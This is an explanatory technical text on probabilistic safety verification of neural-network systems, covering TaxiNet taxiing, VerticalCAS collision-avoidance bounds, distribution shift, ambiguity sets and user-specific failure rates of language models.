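With the query "P=?", the program computes the failure probability, whereas a requirement would set a limit on it. Nobody had specified an acceptable value, so developers and regulators have to judge whether the result is acceptable.

A Markov chain needs a probability for each transition, but nobody can specify the probability of every image a camera might take. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore leave the images out of the model. They treat the camera and the network as a single component that receives the aircraft's true state and returns an estimated state, which is sometimes wrong. To keep the number of states finite, they group positions into five bands (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and headings into three (straight, left and right).

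The error rates come from 11,108 test images for which the true position and heading are known. Counting how often the network put images of each true state into each estimated state gives a table called a confusion matrix. For example, the aircraft pointed straight ahead in 7,035 images and the network read 4,748 of them correctly, so the estimated probability of a correct reading is 4748/7035 = 0.675. The full set of rates for heading is:

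| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 2,101 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

The network put 70% of the images in the correct heading band and 62% in the correct position band. It did much better when the aircraft pointed left than when it pointed right, possibly because of where the camera sits.

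### From error rates to a failure probability

In each step, the Markov chain draws an estimated position and an estimated heading according to the measured rates, the controller applies a fixed rule to these estimates, and the aircraft moves accordingly. For example, if the estimates are "centre" and "pointing left", the controller steers right.

Suppose that the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. The correct action is to go straight, and the controller does so with probability 0.61. It steers left with probability 0.12 and right with probability 0.27, mostly because the network often misreads a straight heading as left. A mistaken right turn leaves the aircraft right of centre and pointing right, which is the heading that the network reads worst. With probability 0.20 the controller then goes straight instead of correcting, and the aircraft drifts into the far-right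 band. From there it goes straight again with probability 0.17 and leaves the taxiway. This path has probability

0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.009.

The mirror-image path to the left has a probability of only about 0.00006, because the network rarely misreads an aircraft that is pointing left.

PRISM, the checking program, adds up the probabilities of all such paths. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the totals as curves. Multiplying out their published rates shows that after three moves, the aircraft has about a 0.9% probability of having left the taxiway and a 1.7% probability of having turned too far. After 29 moves, these probabilities are about 21% and 25%.

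An aircraft that failed this often would be useless, but the model is too coarse to predict the real aircraft's failure probability well. TaxiNet's average error is about 1.2 metres in position and 7.9 degrees in heading. A small error near the edge of a band can put the estimate in the wrong band, and the modelled controller then makes a full turn. A controller that used the estimates in metres and degrees would make a small correction instead, so the real failure probability could be much lower. This isn't guaranteed, because the model's simplifications could also hide risks.

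The calculation is more useful for comparing designs, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did with a run-time guard. The guard is a set of rules, extracted from a separate set of 5,554 images, that identify patterns of activity inside the network associated with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, it aborts.

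Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the guard. Accuracy on those images was 76% for heading and 66% for position, improvements of six and three percentage points. These gains roughly halve the failure probabilities after three moves, to about 0.4% for leaving the taxiway and 0.8% for turning too far. After 29 moves, the probabilities are about 14% and 13%. Modest gains in accuracy have this large an effect because the aircraft usually fails through several errors in succession, and the guard makes each error less likely.

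### What the TaxiNet result assumes

The reference distribution is the set of conditions under which the 11,108 images were taken. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images for each state are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and that the aircraft will meet the same distribution in use. They call relaxing this assumption an important task for future research. If the assumption holds, the sample is large enough to estimate most of the rates well. For example, the 30.4% rate of misreading "straight" as "left" is accurate to within about one percentage point.

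The model also treats errors as independent in two ways. It draws the position error and the heading error separately, which Păsăreanu and colleagues chose for simplicity and could avoid by counting the pairs together. It also draws new errors at every step regardless of the previous step, although real causes of error, such as low sun or a wet surface, can last for many images. In the model, the probability of two mistaken right turns in a row, which take the aircraft past the heading limit, is about 0.266 × 0.037, or 1%. If every first mistake lasted for two steps, the probability would be 27%.

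The guard also depends on the independence assumption. If rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.179^10, or about three in 100 million, so aborts would be extremely rare. They could be more common in practice, because ten photographs taken moments apart in the same glare might all be rejected.

To allow for sampling error, Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, a program that turns the counts in the confusion matrix into a confidence interval for the failure probability. At confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the intervals were narrower with the guard than without it. But within a two-hour limit, FACT could handle only a horizon of N = 4, which allows three moves, while PRISM computed its single estimate for N = 30 in less than a tenth of a second.

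Even for three moves, Păsăreanu and colleagues had to leave out transitions that never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left was read as "right", so the model gives that error a probability of zero. By the zero-failure rule, the data show only that the rate is below about 0.14%, at 95% confidence. With two moves, the one case small enough to run both ways, leaving out these transitions barely changed the interval. FACT also gave erratic intervals for the probability of aborting, which was around one in a million. They suspect that the program's numerical optimiser could not handle such small values, and the airliner limit of 10^−9 is a thousand times smaller.

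Another approach needs no error rates. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, analysed the controller and the aircraft without the network and derived which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe. A monitor can then check the network's output against these sequences while the aircraft taxis. The resulting guarantee doesn't depend on representative images, though it still depends on the models of the controller and the aircraft. The drawback is that the monitor receives only the estimates, so it must reject any sequence that could be dangerous for some true position. The error rates are still useful for predicting how often the monitor would intervene.

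### Bounding a collision-avoidance network

For some networks, researchers can prove what the output will be across a range of inputs. This is impractical for TaxiNet, whose input is a 360 by 200 pixel image in three colours, or 216,000 numbers. The collision-avoidance networks studied in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) take only four numbers as input.

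These networks are loosely modelled on ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of a possible collision and tell them how to avoid it. ACAS X looks up its advice in a very large table, which engineers computed in advance by solving an MDP. Neural networks trained to imitate the table need about a thousandth of the storage, but they don't copy it perfectly.

The simplified system, VerticalCAS, gives only vertical advice. Its inputs are the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time until they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. Once a second it issues one of nine advisories, such as "clear of conflict", "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It uses a separate small network for each possible previous advisory. The failure event is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and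 100 feet vertically.

In an earlier study of such networks, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) used no probabilities. They computed every position the aircraft could reach and checked whether any was a near collision. They proved the vertical system safe against an intruder in level flight, provided that the pilot's acceleration stayed within 5 feet per second squared of the expected value, but the proof failed when they allowed a deviation of 6.

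A three-second delay in the pilot's response also made the proof fail, because the network could keep reversing its advice while the pilot was still following an older instruction. Preventing repeated reversals fixed this. But proving that a near collision can never happen requires narrow limits on the pilot's behaviour, so Katz and colleagues assigned probabilities to the accelerations.

Their method divides the possible inputs into small boxes called cells. For each cell, a neural-network verification program finds the set of all advisories that the network could issue somewhere in it. If the network issues "climb" throughout a cell, the set contains only that advisory. If the cell crosses a boundary between advisories, the set might contain both "climb" and "do not descend". The analysis then treats every advisory in the set as possible at every point in the cell.

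Next the program works backwards from the moment when the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Cells that overlap the near-collision region get a probability of 1. For an earlier cell c, the bound is

bound(c) = the maximum over advisories a in the cell's set of the sum over outcomes i of pᵢ × worstᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of one combination of accelerations, and worstᵢ is the highest bound among the cells that the aircraft could then reach.

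Suppose a cell's set contains "climb" and "do not descend", and each advisory has three possible outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the worst next cells for the three outcomes of "climb" have bounds of 0.01, 0 and 0.10, the weighted sum is 0.025. If the weighted sum for "do not descend" is 0.04, the cell's bound is 0.04, the larger of the two.

The result is an upper limit because each approximation can only raise it. At any actual point, the network issues one advisory from the set, so the maximum over the set is at least as high as the true value. The aircraft's next position lies in one of the reachable cells, and the calculation uses the cell with the highest failure probability. PCTL verification of an MDP takes the same kind of maximum when the policy is unknown. Here the network's policy is fixed, but the maximum is still needed because each cell covers many inputs, for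 which the network may issue different advisories.

### How refinement lowered the bound

Large cells make the bound useless. Katz and colleagues first tested the method on a simplified version in which the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second. They began by splitting cells only where the network's advice varied, and the bound on a near collision, with 40 seconds to go, was 1.0. It ruled nothing out. They then also split cells wherever the next cells' bounds differed by more than some threshold. Lower thresholds gave smaller cells in the dangerous regions:

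| How the program split the cells | Cells | Computing time | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the advice varied | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Also where the next cells' bounds differed by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| The same, with a threshold of 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| The same, with a threshold of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Also where the bounds for different advisories differed by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

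The network and the assumed pilots were the same in every row, so the bound fell from 1.0 to 0.0268 only because the calculation became more precise. A high bound from this method can therefore result from either a dangerous system or a coarse analysis. The last refinement quadrupled the computing time for a small improvement.

The full-scale version, in which the intruder's vertical speed can vary, took about ten days on nine processor cores. When both aircraft start in level flight 40 seconds before losing horizontal separation, the probability of a near collision is less than 0.0473. For any starting state at 40 seconds, it is less than 0.0605. In the worst case, both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 feet below.

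Katz and colleagues compared these bounds with 1,000 simulations from each of various starting points, and with a similar analysis of the original table. The bounds were somewhat higher than both but followed the same pattern, so most of the remaining failure probability probably comes from the assumed behaviour of the aircraft rather than the network's imperfect copy of the table. Early in the project, the analysis also exposed an error in how the networks had been generated.

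### The assumed pilot

The bound holds only for the assumed pilots. After an instruction to climb, the modelled pilot accelerates upwards at g/3 with probability 0.5, upwards at g/2 with probability 0.3, and downwards at g/3 with probability 0.2, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The response lags the advice by one second. The intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards at g/8, downwards at g/8, or not at all.

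Katz and colleagues call this model conservative, and in one respect it is. Moving the wrong way 20% of the time reduces the pilot's average upward acceleration from about 0.40g to 0.25g, so the aircraft takes longer to get clear. But the model draws a new acceleration every second, so mistakes soon cancel out, and the bound doesn't allow for pilots who are consistently wrong. The probability of accelerating the wrong way for five seconds in a row is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. A pilot who has misunderstood the instruction, or is following a conflicting one from air traffic control, could easily do that. If one pilot in fifty made such a mistake, the true probability of a near collision could exceed the bound.

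The calculation also assumes that the network receives exact altitudes and speeds, and it covers a much simpler system than the one airlines would use. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, note that VerticalCAS limits vertical speeds to 6,000 feet per minute, whereas the standard for the real system goes up to 10,000. They estimate that a table for the full range of conditions would have about 30 times as many entries.

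Christensen and colleagues also remove the network's errors in a different way, by comparing the network with the original table at every grid point and storing a correction wherever the two disagree. Their networks for vertical advice matched the table at about 97.8% of the points. The combined system took up 223 megabytes, against at least 4 gigabytes for a table-only version of ACAS X. Its advice matches the table at every grid point, and it rounds inputs between grid points to the nearest one. But the table itself came from assumed probabilities for how aircraft move, so even an exact copy may be unsafe if those assumptions are wrong.

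### Comparison with aviation limits

The two results use different exposures, and neither is a flight hour. TaxiNet's exposure is a number of steps, and the published model doesn't fix how long a step lasts. From about the sixth move on, the model without the guard fails on roughly 2.3% of moves. Even if each move took an hour, that rate would be more than 2,000 times the FAA's limit of 10^−5 per flight hour for a major failure condition, and "major" is probably a lenient category for leaving a taxiway.

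The collision-avoidance bound applies to an encounter that has already begun, much as a reactor's protection system has a failure probability per demand. Multiplying the bound by the number of encounters per hour gives an hourly rate. At a probability of 0.0605, encounters would have to occur less than once in 60 million flight hours for near collisions to stay below 10^−9 per hour. A near collision is usually not a collision, so this comparison is stricter than the airliner rule. Even so, the bound is about 60 times Sizewell B's target of 10^−3 per demand.

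The two calculations show how far current analysis is from an aviation safety case. Neither shows that the real system would be unsafe, since the TaxiNet model is crude and the collision-avoidance figure is an upper bound. More test images would narrow TaxiNet's confidence intervals but would do nothing about errors that persist from one image to the next. Smaller cells would tighten the collision-avoidance bound, but only down to the true probability under the assumed pilots. To go lower, engineers would need better advice from the networks or evidence that pilots respond better than the model assumes.

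### Perception models that err on the safe side

TaxiNet's failure probability is an estimate that could be too high or too low, whereas the collision-avoidance figure is an upper limit if its assumptions hold. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) sought such limits for a system that relies on a camera. Their example is a car that uses a neural network to detect a stationary obstacle and must brake for it.

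They identify two ways a confusion matrix can mislead. The measured rates contain sampling error, which FACT's intervals account for. The rates also vary within each band. If a detector spots an obstacle 95% of the time at 20 metres and 80% of the time at 25 metres, a single rate for the whole band is too optimistic for its far edge. TaxiNet's bands have the same problem.

The method has three steps:

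1. Divide the distances to the obstacle into bins, and count how often the network detects the obstacle in each.
2. Replace each bin's detection rate with a confidence interval. To have 95% confidence in all the intervals together, with 20 bins, each interval needs a confidence of 1 − 0.05/20 = 99.75%.
3. Widen each interval by the amount that the detection rate changes across the bin, estimated by fitting a smooth curve to all the data.

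PRISM can compute the lowest and highest probabilities of avoiding a collision in the resulting interval model. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with the chosen confidence, the true probability lies between the two. The proof assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much across each bin as the true detection rate does. They found that this assumption largely held in their experiments, but they have no general argument for it.

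Smaller bins contain fewer images, so their confidence intervals are wider, but larger bins need more widening in the third step.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator with a widely used object detector. They collected 181,000 detection results from 500 approaches to a parked car, then ran the braking system 500 times from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. It crashed 330 times (66%). The interval from their method contained the observed crash rate for every bin size they tried. A model built from the measured rates alone, without confidence intervals, never did. Without the third step, the interval contained the crash rate only for small bins.

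This is good evidence that point estimates of perception errors can give a badly wrong answer about a whole system. It is weaker evidence for the exact confidence level, because the 181,000 results came from only 500 approaches and successive images from one approach are not independent. The calculated intervals may therefore be too narrow.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses similar uncertainty estimates to restrict what an aircraft does while taxiing. The taxiing task is simulated with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. The network returns a set of possible states instead of one estimate, calibrated to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A "shield" then permits only the actions that are acceptable for every state in the set.

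The shield generally made failures less likely, but sometimes it permitted no action and the robot got stuck. At 95% coverage, the robot completed its run more often than with a shield that relied on a single estimate. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets were larger, so the robot failed less often but got stuck much more often and completed fewer runs. Scarbro and colleagues have not yet proved an overall safety limit for the shielded robot. One obstacle is that the shield changes where the robot goes, so the images it encounters no longer match the ones used for calibration.

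Error rates for each true state avoid this difficulty, because they don't depend on how often the controller visits that state. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) therefore puts a confidence interval around each rate. The method tracks all beliefs about the aircraft's position that fit the intervals and the observations so far, and permits an action only if it is likely enough to be safe under all of them. The version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest of the paper's four test problems, but a faster version without one uses sampling.

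Their intervals account for sampling error under the conditions in which the data were collected. They may not cover the error rates under other conditions, and TaxiNet's error rates change with the light. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports tests in which the network misread far more images in dark conditions than in bright ones.

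## A camera-guided system in a new environment

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* includes extracts from TaxiNet's confusion matrices for bright light and for the dark. For an aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the network correctly classified 964 of 1,056 bright images (91%) and 499 of 1,147 dark images (44%). It misclassified 621 of the dark images (54%) as an aircraft pointing left, compared with 44 of the bright ones (4%).

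The extracts show only four of the fifteen states the network can report. Every reading in the other eleven columns is an error, so the true accuracies are at most 91% and 44%. But the gap doesn't depend on the missing columns, since across all states the network read the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones.

The same study built a Markov chain for each condition and calculated how likely the aircraft is to leave its safety limits within 40 steps. The aircraft starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9, and the calculation takes the worst case for the remaining probability.

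| Light during the 40 steps | Probability of leaving the limits |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

The absolute failure probabilities are rough because the model is as coarse as the one in the first analysis of TaxiNet. The differences between rows are more reliable because only the light changes. A failure probability depends on both the system and the distribution of conditions, so TaxiNet has no single failure probability without specified lighting conditions.

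The pooled row assumes that each image is bright or dark at random, regardless of the one before, which doesn't happen on a real taxiway. If half of all taxi runs took place in bright light and half in the dark, the average failure probability would be at most 29%. That is close to the pooled figure, but each run's failure probability would be near 3% or near 55%. An average over a language model's users can hide similar differences.

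### Which shifts reweighting can correct

A distribution shift is a difference between the reference distribution and the conditions in which the system operates. Let x be an input, such as an image, and y the correct answer, here the aircraft's true position and heading. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of shift.

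In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Nightfall is an example, because a dark image taken from a centred aircraft still means "centred". In a label shift, some answers become more or less common, but the inputs for each answer look the same. This happens if a new controller lets the aircraft drift off-centre more often. In a concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. If a mechanic refits the camera a metre to the left, an image that used to mean "centred" now means "a metre to the right".

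Engineers can sometimes correct for a covariate shift without new labelled data, by giving each old image a different weight. If p is the old distribution of images and p′ the new one, then

new error rate = sum over x of p(x) × [p′(x)/p(x)] × error(x),

so each old image counts p′(x)/p(x) times. Suppose that half the test images are dark, and that the network reads 44% of those and 91% of the bright ones correctly. Its accuracy on the test is about 68%. At an airport where 90% of taxiing takes place in the dark, each dark image counts 1.8 times and each bright one 0.2 times, and the accuracy falls to 49%.

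Reweighting works only if the old data contain every condition found in the new environment. If the test included no dark images, p(x) is zero for them and no weight can make up for their absence. Reweighting by p′(y)/p(y) corrects a label shift under the same restriction. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with a new class of object, which reweighting cannot correct because there are no old examples to weight. Reweighting also cannot correct a concept shift, because the old images have labels that are now wrong.

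How a shift is classified also depends on what data the engineers kept. TaxiNet's Markov chain keeps only the error rates for each true state. These rates stay valid if the only change is in which states the aircraft visits. Scarbro and Mangal call a change in the error rates a "deployment shift". Nightfall is a covariate shift for the images but a deployment shift for the table of error rates. Engineers can reweight the images if they still have them and a record of the light in each, but they can't do this with only the pooled table.

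### Checking an old guarantee against new data

Engineers often have a guarantee for one environment, E, and want to know whether it still holds in another, E′. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose a three-step method in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*.

First, they build an interval model from data collected in E, much as Cleaveland and colleagues did for the braking car. They divide the system's states into tiles and compute a confidence interval for the probability of each possible estimate in each tile. The controller and the physics are known, so a program can compute which tiles may follow each combination of tile and estimate.

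Second, a program such as PRISM computes the lowest probability of success in this model, 1 − β, choosing the least favourable next tile as well as the least favourable probabilities. Together, these two steps give a two-level guarantee:

*with probability at least 1 − α over the data from E, the system succeeds in E with probability at least 1 − β.*

The inner probability ranges over journeys and the outer one over the datasets the engineers might have collected. However, the published algorithm divides the permitted error α among the possible estimates in a tile, but not across the tiles. At α = 5%, with the 1,008 tiles of one experiment, about 50 tiles could have an interval that misses a true value. The 95% confidence therefore applies to each tile separately, and extending it to the whole model requires wider intervals.

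In the third step, Peper and colleagues start from the belief that all possible error rates for each tile are equally plausible, and update it with counts from new data collected in E′. They then draw many sets of error rates from the updated belief and calculate the fraction, 1 − γ, that lie inside the old intervals.

Suppose a tile has only two possible readings, right and wrong, and the old interval for the probability of a right reading is 85% to 95%. If the network reads 91 of 100 new images correctly, the probability that its true rate in E′ lies inside the interval is about 92%. If it reads 44 of 100 correctly, the probability is nearly zero. If it reads 9 of 10 correctly, the probability is only 41%, because 10 images are too few to rule out rates well outside the interval. A low probability can therefore mean that the environment has changed or that there are too few data.

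The nested statement for the new environment is:

*given the new data and the starting belief, there is a probability of at least 1 − γ that the system succeeds in E′ with probability at least 1 − β.*

The inner probability is now over journeys in E′. The outer one is over the error rates that E′ might have, weighted by how plausible they are after the new data, so it depends on the starting belief. Peper and colleagues' theorem is unclear about this because it states the inner probability for E, although the proof uses E′, and writes the outer one as a probability over new datasets. If E′ lies outside the intervals, the guarantee no longer applies, but the system may still be safe there, for example because the new environment is easier.

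For the statement to hold, the error rates in every tile must lie inside their intervals at the same time. The beliefs about different tiles are independent, so the probability of this is the product of the tiles' individual probabilities, which is about 0.3% for 576 tiles at 99% each. Peper and colleagues report the median of 1 − γ across tiles, because a few tiles with little data pull the minimum down. The median can help detect a changed environment, but it can't be used as the 1 − γ in the theorem.

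### The waypoint and the mountain car

The first experiment uses a simulated agent without a camera. The agent starts at the corner (0, 0) of a 12-by-12 area and must come within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in under 100 steps, without hitting barricades along the two far edges. It has its true position, but its estimate of the waypoint's position contains random errors. Peper and colleagues collected 200 estimates in each of 576 tiles. At α = 5%, the model guarantees a 69% probability of success from the corner and 84% from (7.5, 7.5).

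In the unchanged environment, the agent succeeded in every run across four batches of 1,000, so the bound was loose. Some of that looseness comes from tile size. In a separate comparison, the guaranteed probability rose from 3.6% with tiles one unit wide to 99.98% with tiles half a unit wide. Peper and colleagues don't give the starting point for that comparison.

The environment was changed by adding a fixed offset to the waypoint estimates. The success rate fell to 51% at an offset of 2.45 units and to 2.5% at 3 units. The median of 1 − γ was between 65% and 78% in the four batches without an offset and zero at all ten offsets, so the check separated the two groups perfectly.

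This was an easy test, because even the smallest offset was larger than the 2-unit radius that counts as success. Peper and colleagues left out offsets between 0 and 2.45, where they couldn't establish whether the environment was inside or outside the model, and where an engineer would most need the check.

The second experiment does use images. In the mountain-car problem, a standard test for learning agents, a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one of them. A vision network estimates the car's position from a picture with added noise, and a learned policy chooses the throttle. The model has 1,008 tiles with 100 pictures each. It guarantees a 99.91% probability that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from two reported starting states.

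In both states, the car is high on the hill and at or near its top speed, so the goal is only about three or four steps away. The figure therefore provides little information about the difficult part of the task, building up speed from the valley. The new mountain car data were also collected at the same noise level as the original data. Peper and colleagues therefore report no result for a camera-guided system in a changed environment, and their evidence on detecting change comes only from the waypoint agent.

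In both experiments, a smaller α widens the intervals, which lowers the guaranteed probability of success but makes new data more likely to fit. The width also depends on how much data the engineers collected in E, but not on how much environments differ. With unlimited data from E, the intervals would shrink to single values, and hardly any new environment would fit, even if its differences from E were harmless.

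### A limit that holds for a set of distributions

The alternative is to choose in advance a set of distributions, called an "ambiguity set", that the guarantee must cover. Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2020) describe two common kinds in *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. One contains every distribution with a given mean and variance, and the other contains every distribution within some distance of a reference distribution. A distributionally robust chance constraint requires the probability limit to hold for every distribution in the set.

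The simplest set is a short list, such as the bright and dark conditions in the TaxiNet study, which covers every possible order of bright and dark periods, each 20 steps long. If the aircraft's starting position is drawn from a distribution for which the probability of failure during either kind of period is at most 30.6%, its probability of failing within k periods is at most 1 − 0.694^k, or 52% for two periods. This bound is far too weak for airline use, but it requires no forecast of the light.

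Sets defined by a distance are more general. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) defines the total variation distance between two distributions as the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If a system fails with probability p under the reference distribution and the set has radius r, its failure probability can rise to p + r. For example, a radius of 0.02 covers the case in which 2% of journeys come from any other source, and the system might fail on all of them.

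Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, recommend a set with a different shape, in which no event may be more than M times as likely as under the reference. The failure probability can then rise only to M × p. For a requirement of at most 1%, the two kinds of set compare as follows:

| Set of distributions | Worst failure rate if the reference rate is 0.5% | Highest reference rate that keeps the whole set within 1% |
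|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 0.5% | 1% |
| Total variation up to 0.005 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Total variation up to 0.02 | 2.5% | None |
| Total variation up to 0.1 | 10.5% | None |
| No event more than 2 times as likely | 1% | 0.5% |
| No event more than 10 times as likely | 5% | 0.1% |

Engineers can therefore test under the reference distribution against a stricter limit, and the result covers the whole set. A stricter limit needs more trials. Halving the limit from 1% to 0.5% doubles the number of trials from 299 to 598 under the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence.

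Heinlein and colleagues compared five ways of measuring distance on 25 bell curves with different means and widths. For each measure, they chose the reference that gave the smallest set containing all 25. With the failure rate limited to 1%, the likelihood-ratio set needed M = 2.05 and allowed a reference failure rate of 0.49%. One other measure allowed 0.03%, and the remaining three, including total variation, allowed no failures.

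The comparison favours the likelihood ratio for strict limits, but only if the reference gives some probability to everything that can happen in any distribution in the set. An engineer who generates conditions in a simulator can choose a reference that is wide enough. With only bright images, neither the likelihood ratio nor reweighting works, because the reference gives zero probability to the dark images that occur in the new environment.

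The designer has to choose the size of the set, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) propose that the designer identify the plausible kinds of change and set the size from past periods of stress. They also want designers to report performance both under the reference and in the worst case, so that managers and regulators can see how cautious the choice was. This reporting matters because a developer under pressure to pass can shrink the set. A regulator could also ask for records of how conditions have varied, such as the hours of darkness at each airport the aircraft will use.

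### Probabilities in an open world

A sceptic can object that every set leaves something out. Hodge and colleagues call a setting "open-world" when a system meets data that nobody collected at design time, as happens in road traffic and at airports. The sceptic would conclude that a failure probability is meaningless, because it refers to a distribution that real-world data doesn't come from. Some cases support this objection. Dai and colleagues cite a Waymo recall, disclosed in December 2025 when the company's cars had already driven a very long way, over software that could let cars pass stopped school buses.

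The usual reply is that the claim holds only under certain conditions. Hodge and colleagues tie safety claims to an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system may work, and accept that the guarantees don't hold outside it. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) takes the same position on a learned landing controller. Confidence in the controller depends on the conditions it was tested in, and testers can gradually add harder ones.

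A conditional claim becomes useful when something checks whether the condition holds. Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of journeys inside its stated conditions, and 2% of its journeys fall outside them. If it fails on all the journeys outside those conditions, its overall failure rate could be as high as 2.1%. If a monitor detects 95% of these journeys and hands them to a fallback, such as a human pilot, that fails on 1% of them, the highest possible rate falls to about 0.22%, ignoring false alarms.

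The monitor then needs its own requirement, which Hodge and colleagues recommend stating as a false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. Dai and colleagues add a graded response, in which a first breach restricts what the system may do, repeated breaches switch it to a cautious policy, and a sustained problem requires a person's approval before the system acts.

The objection still applies to the 95% detection rate. Testers can measure how often a monitor recognises unfamiliar conditions only for the conditions they thought to include, so this rate also depends on a reference distribution. The problem is smaller when a sensor can check the condition. For TaxiNet, a light sensor can distinguish day from night, so a claim restricted to bright light is easy to enforce, and a higher failure rate in bright light would refute it. No sensor can detect that an obstacle is of a kind absent from the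 training data, so a claim restricted to familiar obstacles protects a passenger much less.

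## A language model with a different failure rate for each user

TaxiNet failed far more often in the dark than in bright light. A language model's failure rate similarly varies between users, because a student checking homework and an engineer writing database code send it very different requests. Zhao (2026) therefore argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a failure rate describes a model together with a particular group of users and how they use it.

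Zhao's position paper applies the vocabulary of software reliability engineering to language models. It contains no experiment, and the figures in its main example are invented. The evidence on how much users differ comes from other studies.

### The operational profile

An operational profile is the probability distribution of the demands that a system receives in use. A demand is one complete use of the service, such as a single question or a whole conversation about a disputed bill. J. D. Musa described operational profiles for software engineers in 1993. In the terms used so far, an operational profile is the reference distribution for one user or group of users.

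The probability of failure on demand is the probability that the system fails on the next demand from that profile. The target of 10^−3 for the Sizewell B reactor was of this type. The standard IEC 61508 reserves the term for dangerous failures of safety equipment, but the same formula works for any kind of failure:

probability of failure on demand = sum over kinds k of (share of requests of kind k) × (failure rate on kind k).

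Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of easy requests and 5% of hard ones. If 5% of a user's requests are hard, the probability that a given request fails is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.345%. If half of a user's requests are hard, it is 2.55%, more than seven times as high. Over 100 independent requests, the first user has a 29% chance of at least one failure and the second a 92% chance.

If the two users send equal numbers of requests, the developer will measure an average failure rate of 1.45%, which is about four times the first user's true rate and little more than half the second's. The model meets a requirement of "at most 1%" for the first user but not for the second, so one published rate can't serve as a specification for both.

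A benchmark also has a profile, set by how many questions of each kind its makers included. Zhao points out that many benchmarks favour difficult questions because they are meant to expose weaknesses. Testers can still use such results if they know each question's kind and reweight the kinds to match a user's profile.

### How much users differ

Anthropic (2026) compared users of its Claude models during one week in February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow type of task, and about 4 when Anthropic also controlled for model, purpose and country. The mix of tasks therefore explains only part of the difference.

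Practice may explain some of the rest, but the long-standing group excludes people who found Claude unhelpful and left. Claude also judged whether its own conversations had succeeded. An earlier Anthropic report found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that take a human longer, so the mix of tasks also affects the success rate.

Wording affects the quality of a model's answer even when the request is the same. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a model to translate real Chinese requests into English at set levels of fluency, and gave a sample of 5,000 translations to 34 open-weight models. For aspects of writing such as content or spelling, each one-point increase on a four-point scale was associated with answers scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. By comparison, answers from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. *LLM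 Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that every model tested did worse for users with less education or weaker English, and that the gap was largest for users with both.

A low average failure rate can also hide a few requests that nearly always fail. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes tests that filled question templates with different names and other details. Failures clustered on a few of these details and recurred when the model answered the same question again. A failure rate of 0.1% on easy requests might therefore mean that one request in a thousand fails every time. Someone who sends the same request every morning would then have a failure rate of either 0% or 100%.

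### Ranges of prior belief

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a method that combines test results with a profile. It estimates a success rate for each kind of task, drawing on results from related kinds, and weights each estimate by that kind's share of the profile. The method is Bayesian, so it needs a prior belief about the success rates. Because assessors rarely agree on one prior, HIP-LLM uses a range of them and reports the highest and lowest results.

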